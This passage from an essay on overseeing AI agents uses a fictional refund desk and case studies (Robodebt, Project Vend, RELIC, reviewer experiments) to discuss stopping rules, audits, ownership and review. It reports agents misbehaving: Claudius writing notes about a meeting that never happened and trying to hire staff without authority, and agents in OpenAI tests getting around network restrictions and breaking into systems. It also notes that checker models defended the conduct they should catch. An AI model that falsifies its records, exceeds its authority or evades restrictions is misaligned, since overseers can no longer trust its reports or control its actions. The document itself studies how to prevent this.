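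### Stopping to ask

The simplest measure is to have the agent stop and ask when it is unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. It measured work in turns, each ending when the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

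People who had used the agent about ten times interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. But in over 40% of sessions, experienced users let the agent run without approving each action, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder work that needs more intervention.

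The reasons for stopping matter more to the retailer than the totals. When the agent stopped itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 11% of the time to get approval before acting. When people interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In those cases, the agent lacked something a person knew and had not stopped to ask for it.

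These results come from a company studying its own product, and Claude itself classified the reasons. They don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments. Programmers can also test code to see whether it works, whereas a wrongly refused refund looks the same as a correctly refused one.

Cursor, which makes another coding agent, uses fixed rules to decide on most of the agent's actions and a separate model to review the rest, rather than relying on the agent to stop itself. By the company's own figures, this model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It sends the agent an explanation when it blocks an action, so the agent can often find a safer way to proceed without interrupting the user.

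An agent that asks only when it is uncertain will not ask about the lamp, because 38 is clearly more than 30. The retailer therefore needs some triggers that do not depend on the agent's confidence. For example, it could require the agent to stop whenever a customer disputes a fact in the record. If this sent 5% of requests to clerks, they would receive 50 a day, a little more than one clerk's work.

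### Making decisions in reversible stages

Stopping is less urgent if somebody can undo the action later. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. This is reassuring for programming, but almost every decision at a refund desk ends with an email to a customer. The retailer can reverse a refusal only if the customer contests it, and some customers will give up.

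The organisation could split the refusal into two messages. The agent would first state the fact its decision depends on: "Our records show that your lamp arrived on 2 May. Is that right?" It would refuse only after giving the customer a few days to reply. If the date is wrong, the customer is most likely to know, and asking takes almost no effort.

Robodebt also had stages: a letter, then a debt, then debt collectors or the seizure of a tax refund. But a person who did nothing moved automatically to the next stage, and many did nothing because the letter never reached them. So the retailer also has to decide how its agent should treat a customer who does not reply. A customer who does not answer the question about her lamp may be on holiday. The agent can refuse the refund for now, but it should readily reopen the request if she writes a month later.

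The same applies to introducing the agent. The department went from about 1,000 recipients in a limited release to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating its earlier trials. A gradual introduction protects people only if somebody reads the results before the next stage and has the power to delay it. The retailer might give the agent 1,000 requests in the first month and write down beforehand how many mistakes would stop it from getting more.

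### Hearing facts that the system cannot see

Staff and customers often know things that aren't in any database. Johnson recommends giving staff a routine way to report that something feels wrong, in their own words and without having to justify it. He argues against having an AI summarise the reports, because the organisation would be using AI to check AI's work. One report may mean nothing, but thirty similar ones from different places are useful. He adds that it is rational for employees to defer to the AI if nobody blames them for following it and they alone bear the risk of overruling it. His article does not test this advice, but the department's treatment of Taylor supports his point that people need to be able to voice doubt safely. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback and a process for managers to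 respond to it.

A clerk at the refund desk might write only "lots of angry people about late parcels this week". Someone who can change the system has to read these notes, perhaps every Friday, and tell the clerk what happened as a result. If clerks never hear back, they will probably stop writing them.

Customers also need a way to add facts, and a language model is better for this than Robodebt's online form, which had fixed fields. An agent can read "it sat in your courier's depot for a fortnight" and look up the tracking number. The retailer must still allow such a fact to change the outcome. Customers will sometimes lie, so the retailer could accept an unverified explanation for a £40 lamp and ask for proof for anything expensive.

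If the agent still refuses, the customer should be able to appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. To make a sensible appeal, she needs to know why the agent refused. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so recipients could hardly say where the calculation had gone wrong. The Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and a plain-language explanation of how the process works.

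The tribunal's experience suggests that whoever overturns a decision should also ask whether the agent would make the same mistake again and, if so, send the case to the person who can change the rule. An organisation cannot tell from appeals alone how common a mistake is. If the agent wrongly refuses 200 customers in a month and one in twenty of them appeals, the retailer will see only ten appeals. Spread among 25 clerks, these may look like unrelated complaints.

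### Why a second model may miss the same error

In theory, having another model check every decision would catch most errors. If the agent gets 1% of the retailer's 20,000 monthly requests wrong, and the checker independently misses one mistake in ten, only 20 of the 200 wrong decisions remain.

That calculation depends on the checks being independent. A checker given the same 38 days and the same 30-day limit will approve the refusal of the lamp every time, leaving all 200 mistakes in place. Two models can also judge cases in similar ways, because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. The models that graded runs in CoworkerBench often defended the conduct they were supposed to catch. According to the O'Reilly article, someone who can trick an agent with hidden instructions may also be able to trick the model guarding it.

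Running the checker several times on the same action shows whether its decisions are consistent. Cursor's engineers found that if their reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four, the policy was usually too vague. But if a model has the wrong date, it will make the same mistake every time, so repetition won't reveal the error.

A checker is more useful if it has information that the agent lacks. A simple program without AI would catch every slow parcel by comparing the dispatch date with the courier's delivery date. But nobody would think to write it unless they already suspected the dates. To find mistakes that nobody suspects, the retailer has to check cases it has no particular reason to doubt.

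### Random audits and systematic errors

If slow parcels account for 1% of requests, the agent will make 200 wrong decisions about refunds each month, worth about £8,000. An auditor who examines *n* randomly chosen requests will find at least one of these with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This comes to about 63% for 100 cases and 95% for 300. Even if each case takes fifteen minutes because the auditor has to look up the delivery or phone the customer, checking 300 cases costs £1,125 at a clerk's wage of £15 an hour.

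The retailer can find mistakes with fewer checks by concentrating on refusals. Suppose the agent refuses 2,000 requests a month and all 200 of its mistakes are among them. One refusal in ten is then wrong, so a random sample of 30 refusals, which takes a day to review, has a 96% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰). The retailer should still check some payments, since the agent may also be paying people it ought to refuse.

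These probabilities assume that the auditor recognises every mistake she sees. If she recognises only half, the chance of finding one among 300 random requests falls to about 78%. If she looks only at the screen the agent used, the chance is zero. A rarer error, affecting one request in a thousand, would still harm 20 customers a month, but an audit of 300 requests would have only a 26% chance of including one.

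Johnson suggests having people handle a random sample of cases, perhaps one in ten, without seeing the AI's answer. This gives the organisation an independent standard and keeps the staff in practice. At the refund desk it would mean 2,000 requests a month, enough work for two and a half clerks, so the retailer may prefer a smaller share. Clerks also disagree with each other, so a difference between the clerk and the agent shows only that somebody should look at the case again.

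If 25 human clerks were wrong as often as the agent, each would make eight mistakes a month and the retailer would lose the same £8,000. But one clerk might misread a receipt and another mistype a sum, so a customer who called again would probably reach someone who got it right. The agent would give her the same wrong answer every time. Its errors also fall on the same group of people. Customers on remote islands might have nearly every late return refused while customers in the city never had a problem, just as Robodebt's false debts fell on people with irregular work.

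However, finding one of the agent's errors is far more useful. An auditor who finds that a clerk has mistyped a sum corrects one refund and may learn nothing about the other 199 mistakes, but if she finds the agent's error about the lamp, she has found the cause of all 200. An engineer can then change the date that the agent uses and correct every instance of the error that afternoon. Robodebt's central error was of this kind, so the department could have corrected it for everybody at the beginning of 2017, when the complaints were already widely reported.

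A correction that applies to every case at once can also introduce a new mistake into all of them. Counting from the delivery date might fail for parcels that the courier never scanned, so the engineer should first run the new rule on a few hundred old requests and have a clerk check each decision that changes. The correction also doesn't help customers the agent has already refused. If the error had run for a year before the audit, 2,400 customers would be owed a total of £96,000. The retailer has to search its records for every refusal that counting from the delivery date would have reversed, and pay those customers without waiting for them to complain.

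## Keeping ownership of decisions over time

The engineer has corrected the retailer's software, so the refund agent now counts a customer's 30 days from the day the parcel arrived. Eighteen months later, the retailer switches to a cheaper courier whose drivers often leave parcels without scanning them. Without a scan, the software counts from the day the parcel left the warehouse, and the agent again starts refusing refunds to customers whose parcels were slow to arrive. By then the engineer has changed jobs, and nobody at the retailer remembers why the delivery date mattered.

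A long-term owner would probably have prevented this. She would have remembered the reason for the correction and asked the new courier about its scans. If she had missed that, she could have noticed refusals rising a few weeks later, connected them with the change of courier and changed the rule. If she had left in the meantime, she would first have worked beside her successor until he could do the same. The retailer still needs somebody to do this work when an agent makes the decisions, and good records cover only part of it.

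### What the builders of a program know

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he calls a theory, and that the code is secondary. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the real world each piece of code deals with and justify its form. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, which lets them change the program without spoiling it.

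His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One team had built a good one, and another team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The new team was highly motivated and had the full code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the builders. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity and made no use of facilities that the documents described at length. The builders spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the builders' help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

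Naur concludes that documents alone can't pass on a program's theory, and that new programmers have to learn it by working closely with people who already have it. He bases this on a few cases he knew at first or second hand, and measured nothing. He also argues that nobody could write the theory down as rules, because it depends on recognising similarities without stated criteria. This point applies less to language models, which learn similarities from examples. But if nobody recorded the reason for a decision, a model can at best infer a plausible one.

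Suppose, in a case like the compiler's, a manager at the refund desk asks an agent to help customers whose bank card has closed. The agent could change the rules to allow refunds to any account these customers name. That would satisfy the request but again allow the fraud that the rule of refunding only to the original card was meant to stop. The clerk who has worked there for eleven years would see the problem at once.

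Some statistical evidence links concentrated ownership to better software. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. They counted anyone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component as a minor contributor. Components with more minor contributors tended to have more failures before and after release, even when the researchers allowed for size and complexity. Components in which one engineer had made a larger share of the changes tended to have fewer failures. This is a correlation, and more people may simply work on difficult components. The study also predates AI agents, so it doesn't show whether an agent that makes most of the changes has the kind of knowledge that a human owner builds up.

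### Instructions that outlive their purpose

Naur calls a program dead once the team that understood it has broken up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when somebody needs to change it. An AI agent that answers thousands of customers a month can be dead in the same sense.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Can Say No?* that an agent may keep following an order after the person who issued it is no longer involved. Suppose fraudsters open hundreds of accounts with a retailer in December, and the finance director tells the refund agent to hold refunds to any account less than a week old. The fraud stops in January. Clerks would probably have asked by February whether to carry on, or quietly stopped, but the agent is still holding refunds in July. If 3% of the retailer's 20,000 monthly refund requests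 come from new accounts, the agent delays 600 refunds a month, nearly all of them to honest customers.

Giving the agent a better memory may not help, because the agent ought to discard this instruction. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which facts changed after agents had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Letting the newest entry override older ones did no better than only adding entries. This is only one test, but it shows that out-of-date memory can be worse than none.

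The model underneath the agent changes too. An experienced clerk interprets an instruction much as she did last year, but a new model may interpret it differently from the previous one. If the instructions ask for "kindness to bereaved customers", one version might waive the 30-day limit while the next sends a sympathetic refusal, which changes the retailer's policy in practice without anyone there deciding to change it.

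### Shops run by agents

Some of the most detailed evidence on agents that run something for months comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius choose the stock, set the prices and deal with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes roughly the first month, in spring 2025. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

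Claudius lost money, partly because it did not reliably learn from its mistakes. One employee questioned offering Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. Its notes were also not always true. After claiming for a while to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened, and used this meeting to explain its behaviour to staff. An owner who wants to know why an agent did something therefore needs the system's logs, because the agent's own notes may be false.

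Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the partners gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a way to set itself reminders, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. They also made it follow procedures, such as researching a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Earlier, it had tended to promise a low price and fast delivery. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the procedures among the most effective changes and calls them "a kind of institutional memory", since with them a worker doesn't have to remember an old mistake to avoid repeating it.

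A second agent, added to manage Claudius, helped much less. It refused over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that the manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

Better records did not prevent mistakes about matters the records didn't cover. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anybody. People repeatedly had to rescue the agents from situations like these.

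The second version as a whole worked better than the first. It is impossible to tell how much the memory and procedures achieved on their own, because Anthropic also replaced the model twice over the same period and employees had begun to tire of haggling with Claudius.

*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project has since led to AI-run shops and cafés. At one of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna wrote an attendance policy for its human staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna then lost track of the policy for months, during which one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the lab reviewed the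 recommendation and carried it out.

Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as writing that Luna "needed a nudge from us". Andon Labs stressed that this was "a single event", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), but the example is still useful because the policy was in Luna's memory all along and nothing prompted Luna to look for it. The retailer could avoid this by having software show the agent the relevant rule when a particular event occurs, such as a worker's third late arrival in a month.

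### A register with expiry dates

A company has to know which agents it is running before anyone can look after them. It should keep a list of the agents and their owners, because otherwise nobody will notice when an agent loses its owner. If a company has 40 agents, each owned by a different manager, and 15% of its managers change jobs each year, about six agents will lose their owner annually.

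In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (2026), the information systems researcher Jonny Holmström proposes a "delegation contract" for each recurring task an agent performs. The contract is an internal record of what the agent may do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop, who owns the arrangement, which version of the system is covered and how to withdraw the agent's authority. He wants managers to write it before the agent can change records or contact customers, and to reapprove it whenever the model, instructions, data or company policy changes. An incident, or an unexplained change in how often staff overrule the agent, should also lead to a review. The contract is a proposal illustrated with an imagined billing agent, so its effect on real errors is unknown.

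A register can be a collection of such records with one addition, an expiry date after which the agent loses its authority unless somebody renews it. In the Robodebt scheme, a citizen's silence moved the case to the next stage. With an expiry date, the managers' silence stops the agent. The retailer can enforce the date by having the agent's login expire on the same day. The entry for the refund agent might look like this:

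| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide refund requests under the returns policy and answer each customer within a day |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, refunds manager. Deputy: Tom Reid |
| Built on | The vendor's model, version 4.2; instructions, version 17; the courier's delivery scans |
| Authority | Refunds up to £100 each and exceptions up to £3,000 a day |
| Temporary instructions | Hold refunds to accounts less than a week old. Finance director, 4 December; ends 31 January |
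| Late effects to watch | Refusals that clerks reverse, parcels without a scan, customers who complain twice |
| Expires | 28 February, or on any change to the model, instructions, courier or returns policy |
| If it expires | The agent drafts replies and clerks send them |
| On retirement | Cancel its logins, pass open requests to clerks, and keep Marsh as owner of its past decisions |

The entry names a person so that others know whom to call, though choosing the right person takes thought. Temporary instructions each have an end date, so the hold on new accounts stops in January even if the finance director forgets about it. The courier appears under both "built on" and "expires" because changing the courier can alter the agent's decisions as much as changing the model.

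The retailer also needs enough clerks to handle requests if it does not renew the agent. If a clerk needs three minutes to check and send each draft, the 1,000 requests that arrive each working day amount to 50 hours of work, or about seven clerks. A retailer that has kept only two will renew the agent on 28 February however badly it is working. Monthly expiry dates for 40 agents would give managers 480 renewals a year, which they would soon approve unread, so it makes sense to reserve short periods for agents that can do serious harm.

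### Recording reasons and when to reopen them

The register shows what the agent does now. A separate decision record explains why, and states what would have to change for somebody to think again. The record for the corrected date could be this short:

On 5 May, Helen Marsh decided to count the 30 days from the courier's delivery scan, because counting from dispatch wrongly refused about 200 customers a month. She rejected allowing three extra days for every parcel, because some take 18 days to arrive. A clerk warned that drivers sometimes forget to scan. For now, the software uses the dispatch date for those parcels. The decision will be reopened if the courier changes or more than 2% of parcels have no scan.

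The last line would have prevented the trouble with the cheaper courier. It works best if software tracks the figure and alerts the owner when it passes 2%, since otherwise somebody has to remember to check. The rejected option is also worth recording, because a successor may well think of it again.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that an organisation write such a record before it acts and add the outcome later. The record should include who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still undo the decision. They want reviews to judge the quality of the decision, not its outcome, so that a reasonable choice that turned out badly is defensible. Like Bovens, they think an explanation is not enough unless it can have consequences. Their proposal mainly concerns the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, but they also mean it to cover ordinary companies'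 decisions and agents' standing instructions.

The project behind the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers, makes a person responsible for each change. Its documentation allows programmers to use AI assistants but forbids AI agents to add the "signed-off-by" line that every patch must carry, because only a human can certify that the contribution may legally go into the kernel. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. A separate "assisted-by" line should name the tool and the model version, which would help if somebody later found that one version made a particular mistake.

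Contributors to the Linux kernel sign the patches they submit, and the maintainers who pass a patch along add their own signatures. A signature does not prove that the contributor understood the code, and she may leave the following week, but the project also keeps a public list of who looks after each part of the kernel and marks parts that nobody looks after as "orphan". A retailer could easily copy this. An agent could propose a change to the refund rules and draft the decision record, but a person would have to sign it, and the register would mark rules without a current owner as orphans.

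### Renewal, handover and retirement

When the vendor releases a new model, the retailer needs to test how it handles individual requests as well as its average score. The owner can keep a file of 500 past requests, including every one the agent has got badly wrong, and run it through the old and new models. If their answers differ on 20 requests, she reads those 20. She should also run the old model twice to see how many of the differences could be due to chance. Both versions have to be available at once for this comparison, so the contract with the vendor should require notice of any change.

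The owner's understanding also matters when reading the 20 requests. A new model that pays a widower by bank transfer without checking his address looks more helpful than the old one, and only somebody who knows about the old fraud will see the missing check as a fault.

Naur's account suggests that a new owner will need more than a folder of documents. The outgoing owner could let her successor make the decisions for a month while she watches and asks him to explain them. He might also propose a change to the rules, such as how to treat parcels left with a neighbour, and she could judge whether it fits the existing rules or only patches them. This takes perhaps a few hours a week and is easy to skip when the outgoing owner has already handed in her notice.

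When an owner leaves without a handover, the deputy can take over if he knows the work. If nobody does, the retailer should narrow the agent's authority, for example by sending all exceptions to clerks, until a new owner has learned the job. Naur thought that reconstructing a program's theory from documents alone was strictly impossible, and recommended that a new team discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. If an agent has 17 versions of instructions that nobody can explain, writing new ones from the current returns policy may take less work than guessing what each old sentence was for. However, the new owner should first search the decision records for old frauds and complaints, which she would otherwise have to learn about from customers.

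Switching off an agent can leave its commitments unmet, such as a replacement item it promised a customer, and can cut off figures that another agent relies on. Its logins and scheduled tasks may remain active, and copies of its instructions may remain in other systems. Someone also has to answer for its past decisions. If a customer whom the agent refused in January complains in June, the organisation still has to explain the refusal, even if it no longer uses the agent.

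### Recovering from failures nobody has seen before

All these procedures need people who understand the work, and a company that buys an agent usually hopes to employ fewer of them. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that employing fewer can destroy a company's ability to recover when something new goes wrong. AI output looks good, so managers conclude that the AI has replaced the skill needed to produce it, and they hire fewer people. The firm slowly loses its experienced staff and the junior jobs in which others would have learned. The agent handles ordinary conditions well, so the loss stays hidden until an unusual failure, when nobody left understands how the system came to be as it is.

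Rohde describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis, and it does not measure how well firms recover before and after replacing staff. Its most concrete evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed they had been faster. They were slower partly because the tools lacked unwritten knowledge of the projects. The trial supports the idea that people can misjudge how much an AI tool has contributed, but it measured speed rather than recovery, and models have improved greatly since.

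There is now direct evidence that written rules can carry some experience from one group of agents to the next. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, let teams of AI agents develop software together, propose rules when they ran into repeated trouble, and revise or retire those rules later. One such rule required a review before anyone changed a part of the code that others relied on. The researchers then gave the rules to fresh agents with empty memories, working on a different product. They compared three conditions, with 30 runs in each:

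| What the new agents inherited | Behaviour that was correct |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| The rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same rules, also built into the software that assigns and checks work | 41.2% |

Text alone produced more than half of the total gain, which is a good result for documentation. Building the rules into the software added about 6.5 percentage points more. This fits the experience with Luna, whose attendance policy had little effect while it was stored in memory but not read. However, the new agents still got most of the behaviour wrong. All of these runs also used one model, so the experiment is little help in predicting what happens when a vendor replaces the model.

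Agents also produce more rules than anyone can show to be useful. In 60 of the runs on two models, they proposed 497 rules, and 393 were still in force at the end. The researchers found sustained use of 280, but could link only 32 to both changes made by other agents and independently checked results. An organisation that let its agents write rules for years without retiring any could end up with something like Naur's compiler after a decade of additions.

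The results weaken Rohde's argument as it applies to failures that have happened before. The agents in *RELIC* learned from recurring friction, and the procedures in Project Vend addressed mistakes that Claudius had already made. Neither project tested a failure that no rule covered. The closest case was the onion contract, which ended well because a person happened to know the law, though a stronger model might have known it too. Whether agents can diagnose new failures in their own work, and how quickly, is still an open empirical question.

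An organisation can also lose track of what its agents are doing while retaining skilled staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of its systems and another company's. OpenAI had plenty of skilled staff, and its engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

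The retailer can measure its ability to recover. Twice a year, it could plant a harmless fault in a copy of the system, such as a courier that stops scanning parcels, and time how long staff take to find the cause with and without the agent's help. It should choose a fault that has no entry in the decision records. If staff take an hour this year and two days next year, the retailer is losing some of its ability to recover, which its ordinary figures would not show.

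The organisation also has to keep recruiting. If it retains seven clerks but doesn't replace the fifth who leave each year, about two will be left after five years (7 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 2.3). Even if both know the work well, each would need about 25 hours to get through one day's requests.

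## Getting people to check the agent's work

Many of the retailer's safeguards depend on a reviewer, a person who checks an agent's output or approves its actions. Here the reviewer is a clerk who reads the agent's proposals and approves or rejects them. Aghion and Tirole's theory gave a reason to expect reviewers to approve nearly everything. Researchers have recently run experiments to measure how much reviewers miss, and a retailer can measure the same thing at its own refund desk.

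### How managers check the work of an "AI employee"

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group, studied whether treating an AI agent as a colleague changes how carefully people check its work. Their paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, reports a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

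About a week after the survey, the researchers gave the managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Some managers were told that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had written them. The drafts themselves were identical. The final analysis covers 813 managers.

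Across all 813 managers, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to how well they found errors, how often they asked for another review, or whom they held accountable.

The label did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already list agents on their charts. The main measure of their reviewing was the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the errors that a manager caught) with precision (the share of the passages she flagged that really were errors):

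F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

In this subgroup, the average F1 score was 0.44 when managers thought a tool had written the drafts and about 16% lower when they thought an AI employee had. Recall fell from 37% to about 30%, and requests for another review rose from 50% to 72%. The managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and about 8 more to the AI system.

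A result from a subgroup is weaker evidence than a result from the whole sample. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at such organisations, there were only about 60 for each label. Comparing many subgroups also makes chance findings more likely. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes but no such subgroup, although the full analysis plan is not public. In a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Heil discusses a newer version of the paper and notes that this was not the main subgroup the researchers had planned to examine.

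Organisations weren't randomly assigned to list agents, either, so some other feature of those that do might explain the result. They tend to be larger, for example. Wiles and her co-authors looked for the same pattern by firm size, industry and how often managers used AI, and did not find it, which makes those explanations less likely.

Some accounts leave out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers described the AI as an employee, and a reader would take this to apply to all the managers.

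If managers relaxed whenever a subordinate had done the work, they should also have relaxed when they thought Alex, the human employee, had written the drafts. In the organisations that list agents, they tended to do the opposite. They caught about 5 percentage points more of the errors than managers who thought a tool had written the drafts, and asked for another review about 14 percentage points less often. These estimates are imprecise. The paper's formal test against the human employee adds little, because it assumes that the human label had the same effect in both kinds of organisation and so gives exactly the same estimate as the comparison with the tool.

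Wiles explains in The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) that managers feel responsible for a human subordinate's mistakes and for their own mistakes with a tool, but not for an AI employee's mistakes. She told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that the managers who asked for another review were "kicking it down the road".

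Those requests may have been sensible. The managers knew that asking would win them extra prize tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lose them tickets if they had caught more. Most had caught fewer than half, so asking was usually the right choice. By the paper's own measure, the managers in the subgroup who read about ALEX-3 were better at asking when they needed to.

Managers who thought they were checking a tool's work caught only about 41% of the errors, and the other labels made hardly any difference on average. This result should worry the retailer most, and it does not depend on the subgroup. The managers were experienced and knew they were reviewing, though they had only about four minutes per document to finish all five. The retailer can avoid giving its agent a name and a job title, which costs nothing, but it should not expect this to fix poor reviewing.

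### Why a rational worker may check too little

People may check an AI's work poorly even when they are neither lazy nor too trusting. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. She chooses the option that is best for her, which may not be best for her employer.

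Suppose she gains 8 units if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. She succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Doing the task herself takes effort that costs her 1 unit, while delegating costs nothing. (These are the settings of the paper's own illustration, for a fairly efficient worker.) Her payoff from doing the task is

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.50,

and her payoff from delegating without checking is

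0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.10.

If she delegates and checks, her payoff depends on how good she is at spotting errors. Checking also takes effort, and each extra bit of effort finds fewer errors than the last. Two workers who differ very slightly in this ability will make different choices:

| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI errors she would catch | 34.5% | 35.4% |
| Her payoff from doing the task | 3.50 | 3.50 |
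| Her payoff from delegating and checking | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| What she chooses | Does the task | Delegates and checks |
| Chance that the task succeeds | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Value to the employer | 7.20 | 7.05 |

Worker B is the better checker, but her employer gets less from her. The employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears only 30% of the cost of her effort, so it loses more from the extra failures than it gains from the effort she saves.

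The loss is much larger when a worker delegates without checking at all. Suppose a slower worker, for whom doing the task costs 1.5 units, is so poor at finding errors that even a little checking costs her more than it returns. She gets 3.00 from doing the task and 3.10 from delegating it, so she delegates. The success rate falls from 75% to 65%, and the value to her employer from 7.05 to 4.90.

A more reliable AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and an equally poor checker can do the task herself with effort worth 1 unit. She will switch from doing the task (worth 3.50 to her) to delegating it unchecked (3.80). Her employer's value falls from 7.20 to 6.20, because the AI is now good enough for her to use but still less reliable than she is. The problem disappears once the AI is more reliable than the worker. An agent in late 2026 may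 well have reached that point for ordinary refunds, while a clerk may still do better with cases involving a disputed delivery date or a bereavement.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician alone matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about two-thirds as long as without it. This looks like the model's trade-off of some accuracy for less effort. But the drop from 44.7% to 39.5% is only two cases out of 38, and Huang and colleagues present the result as an illustration, not a test.

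Other evidence suggests that people rely on AI too much. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, even where the AI was less accurate. In a 2026 survey of 6,000 office workers by the AI vendor Glean, 69% of those who used AI admitted passing on work they could not stand behind, according to the newsletter Confluence (2026). Some had delivered work they could not explain, and others had passed on output they thought was wrong. The same workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, which includes checking it. Surveys like this depend on what people choose to admit and what they count as AI use, so the percentages are rough. Still, the results fit the idea that people stop checking when it takes too much time.

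Judging by the model, the retailer should decide how much clerks check, rather than leaving that to each clerk. For each kind of request, it can have a clerk do the work, have a clerk check the agent's work, or leave the request to the agent. Paying clerks for checking also helps in the model if somebody can observe the checking. In practice, a manager can easily see that a clerk opened a file, but it is much harder to tell whether she read it.

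### What happens to attention at two minutes a case

Suppose the agent refers 20% of the retailer's 20,000 monthly requests, or 4,000 cases, to clerks with a proposed decision. These cases are harder than the average refund, so a proper check takes six minutes per case, or 400 hours a month in total. If a full-time clerk works 160 hours a month, the retailer needs 2.5 clerks who do nothing else, without allowing for breaks.

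The finance director might ask for the same 4,000 checks to be done in two minutes each. This would take 133 hours, less than a month's work for one clerk, and save £4,000 at £15 an hour. A person would still approve every case, but she would only have time to read the agent's summary and press "approve". She would lose the time that six minutes gave her to read the customer's messages, look up the courier's tracking record and compare both with the policy.

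A formula that Huang and colleagues use for the link between effort and detection gives a rough idea of the damage. If checking for *t* minutes finds an error with probability

1 − e^(−*kt*),

and six minutes finds 80% of errors, then *k* is about 0.27 and two minutes finds only 42%. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 proposals are wrong. The clerks would miss 40 of them at six minutes and 117 at two.

This is too optimistic for errors like the slow parcel, which a clerk will always miss if she has no time to open the tracking record. The clerks will also struggle to tell the finance director that anything is wrong, since they don't know what they have missed.

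### Choosing what to review

If each of the 77 extra missed errors were a £40 refund, they would cost about £3,080, which is less than the £4,000 saved. The two-minute check is therefore the better choice if only money matters. It is a mistake, though, to spend the same time on every case.

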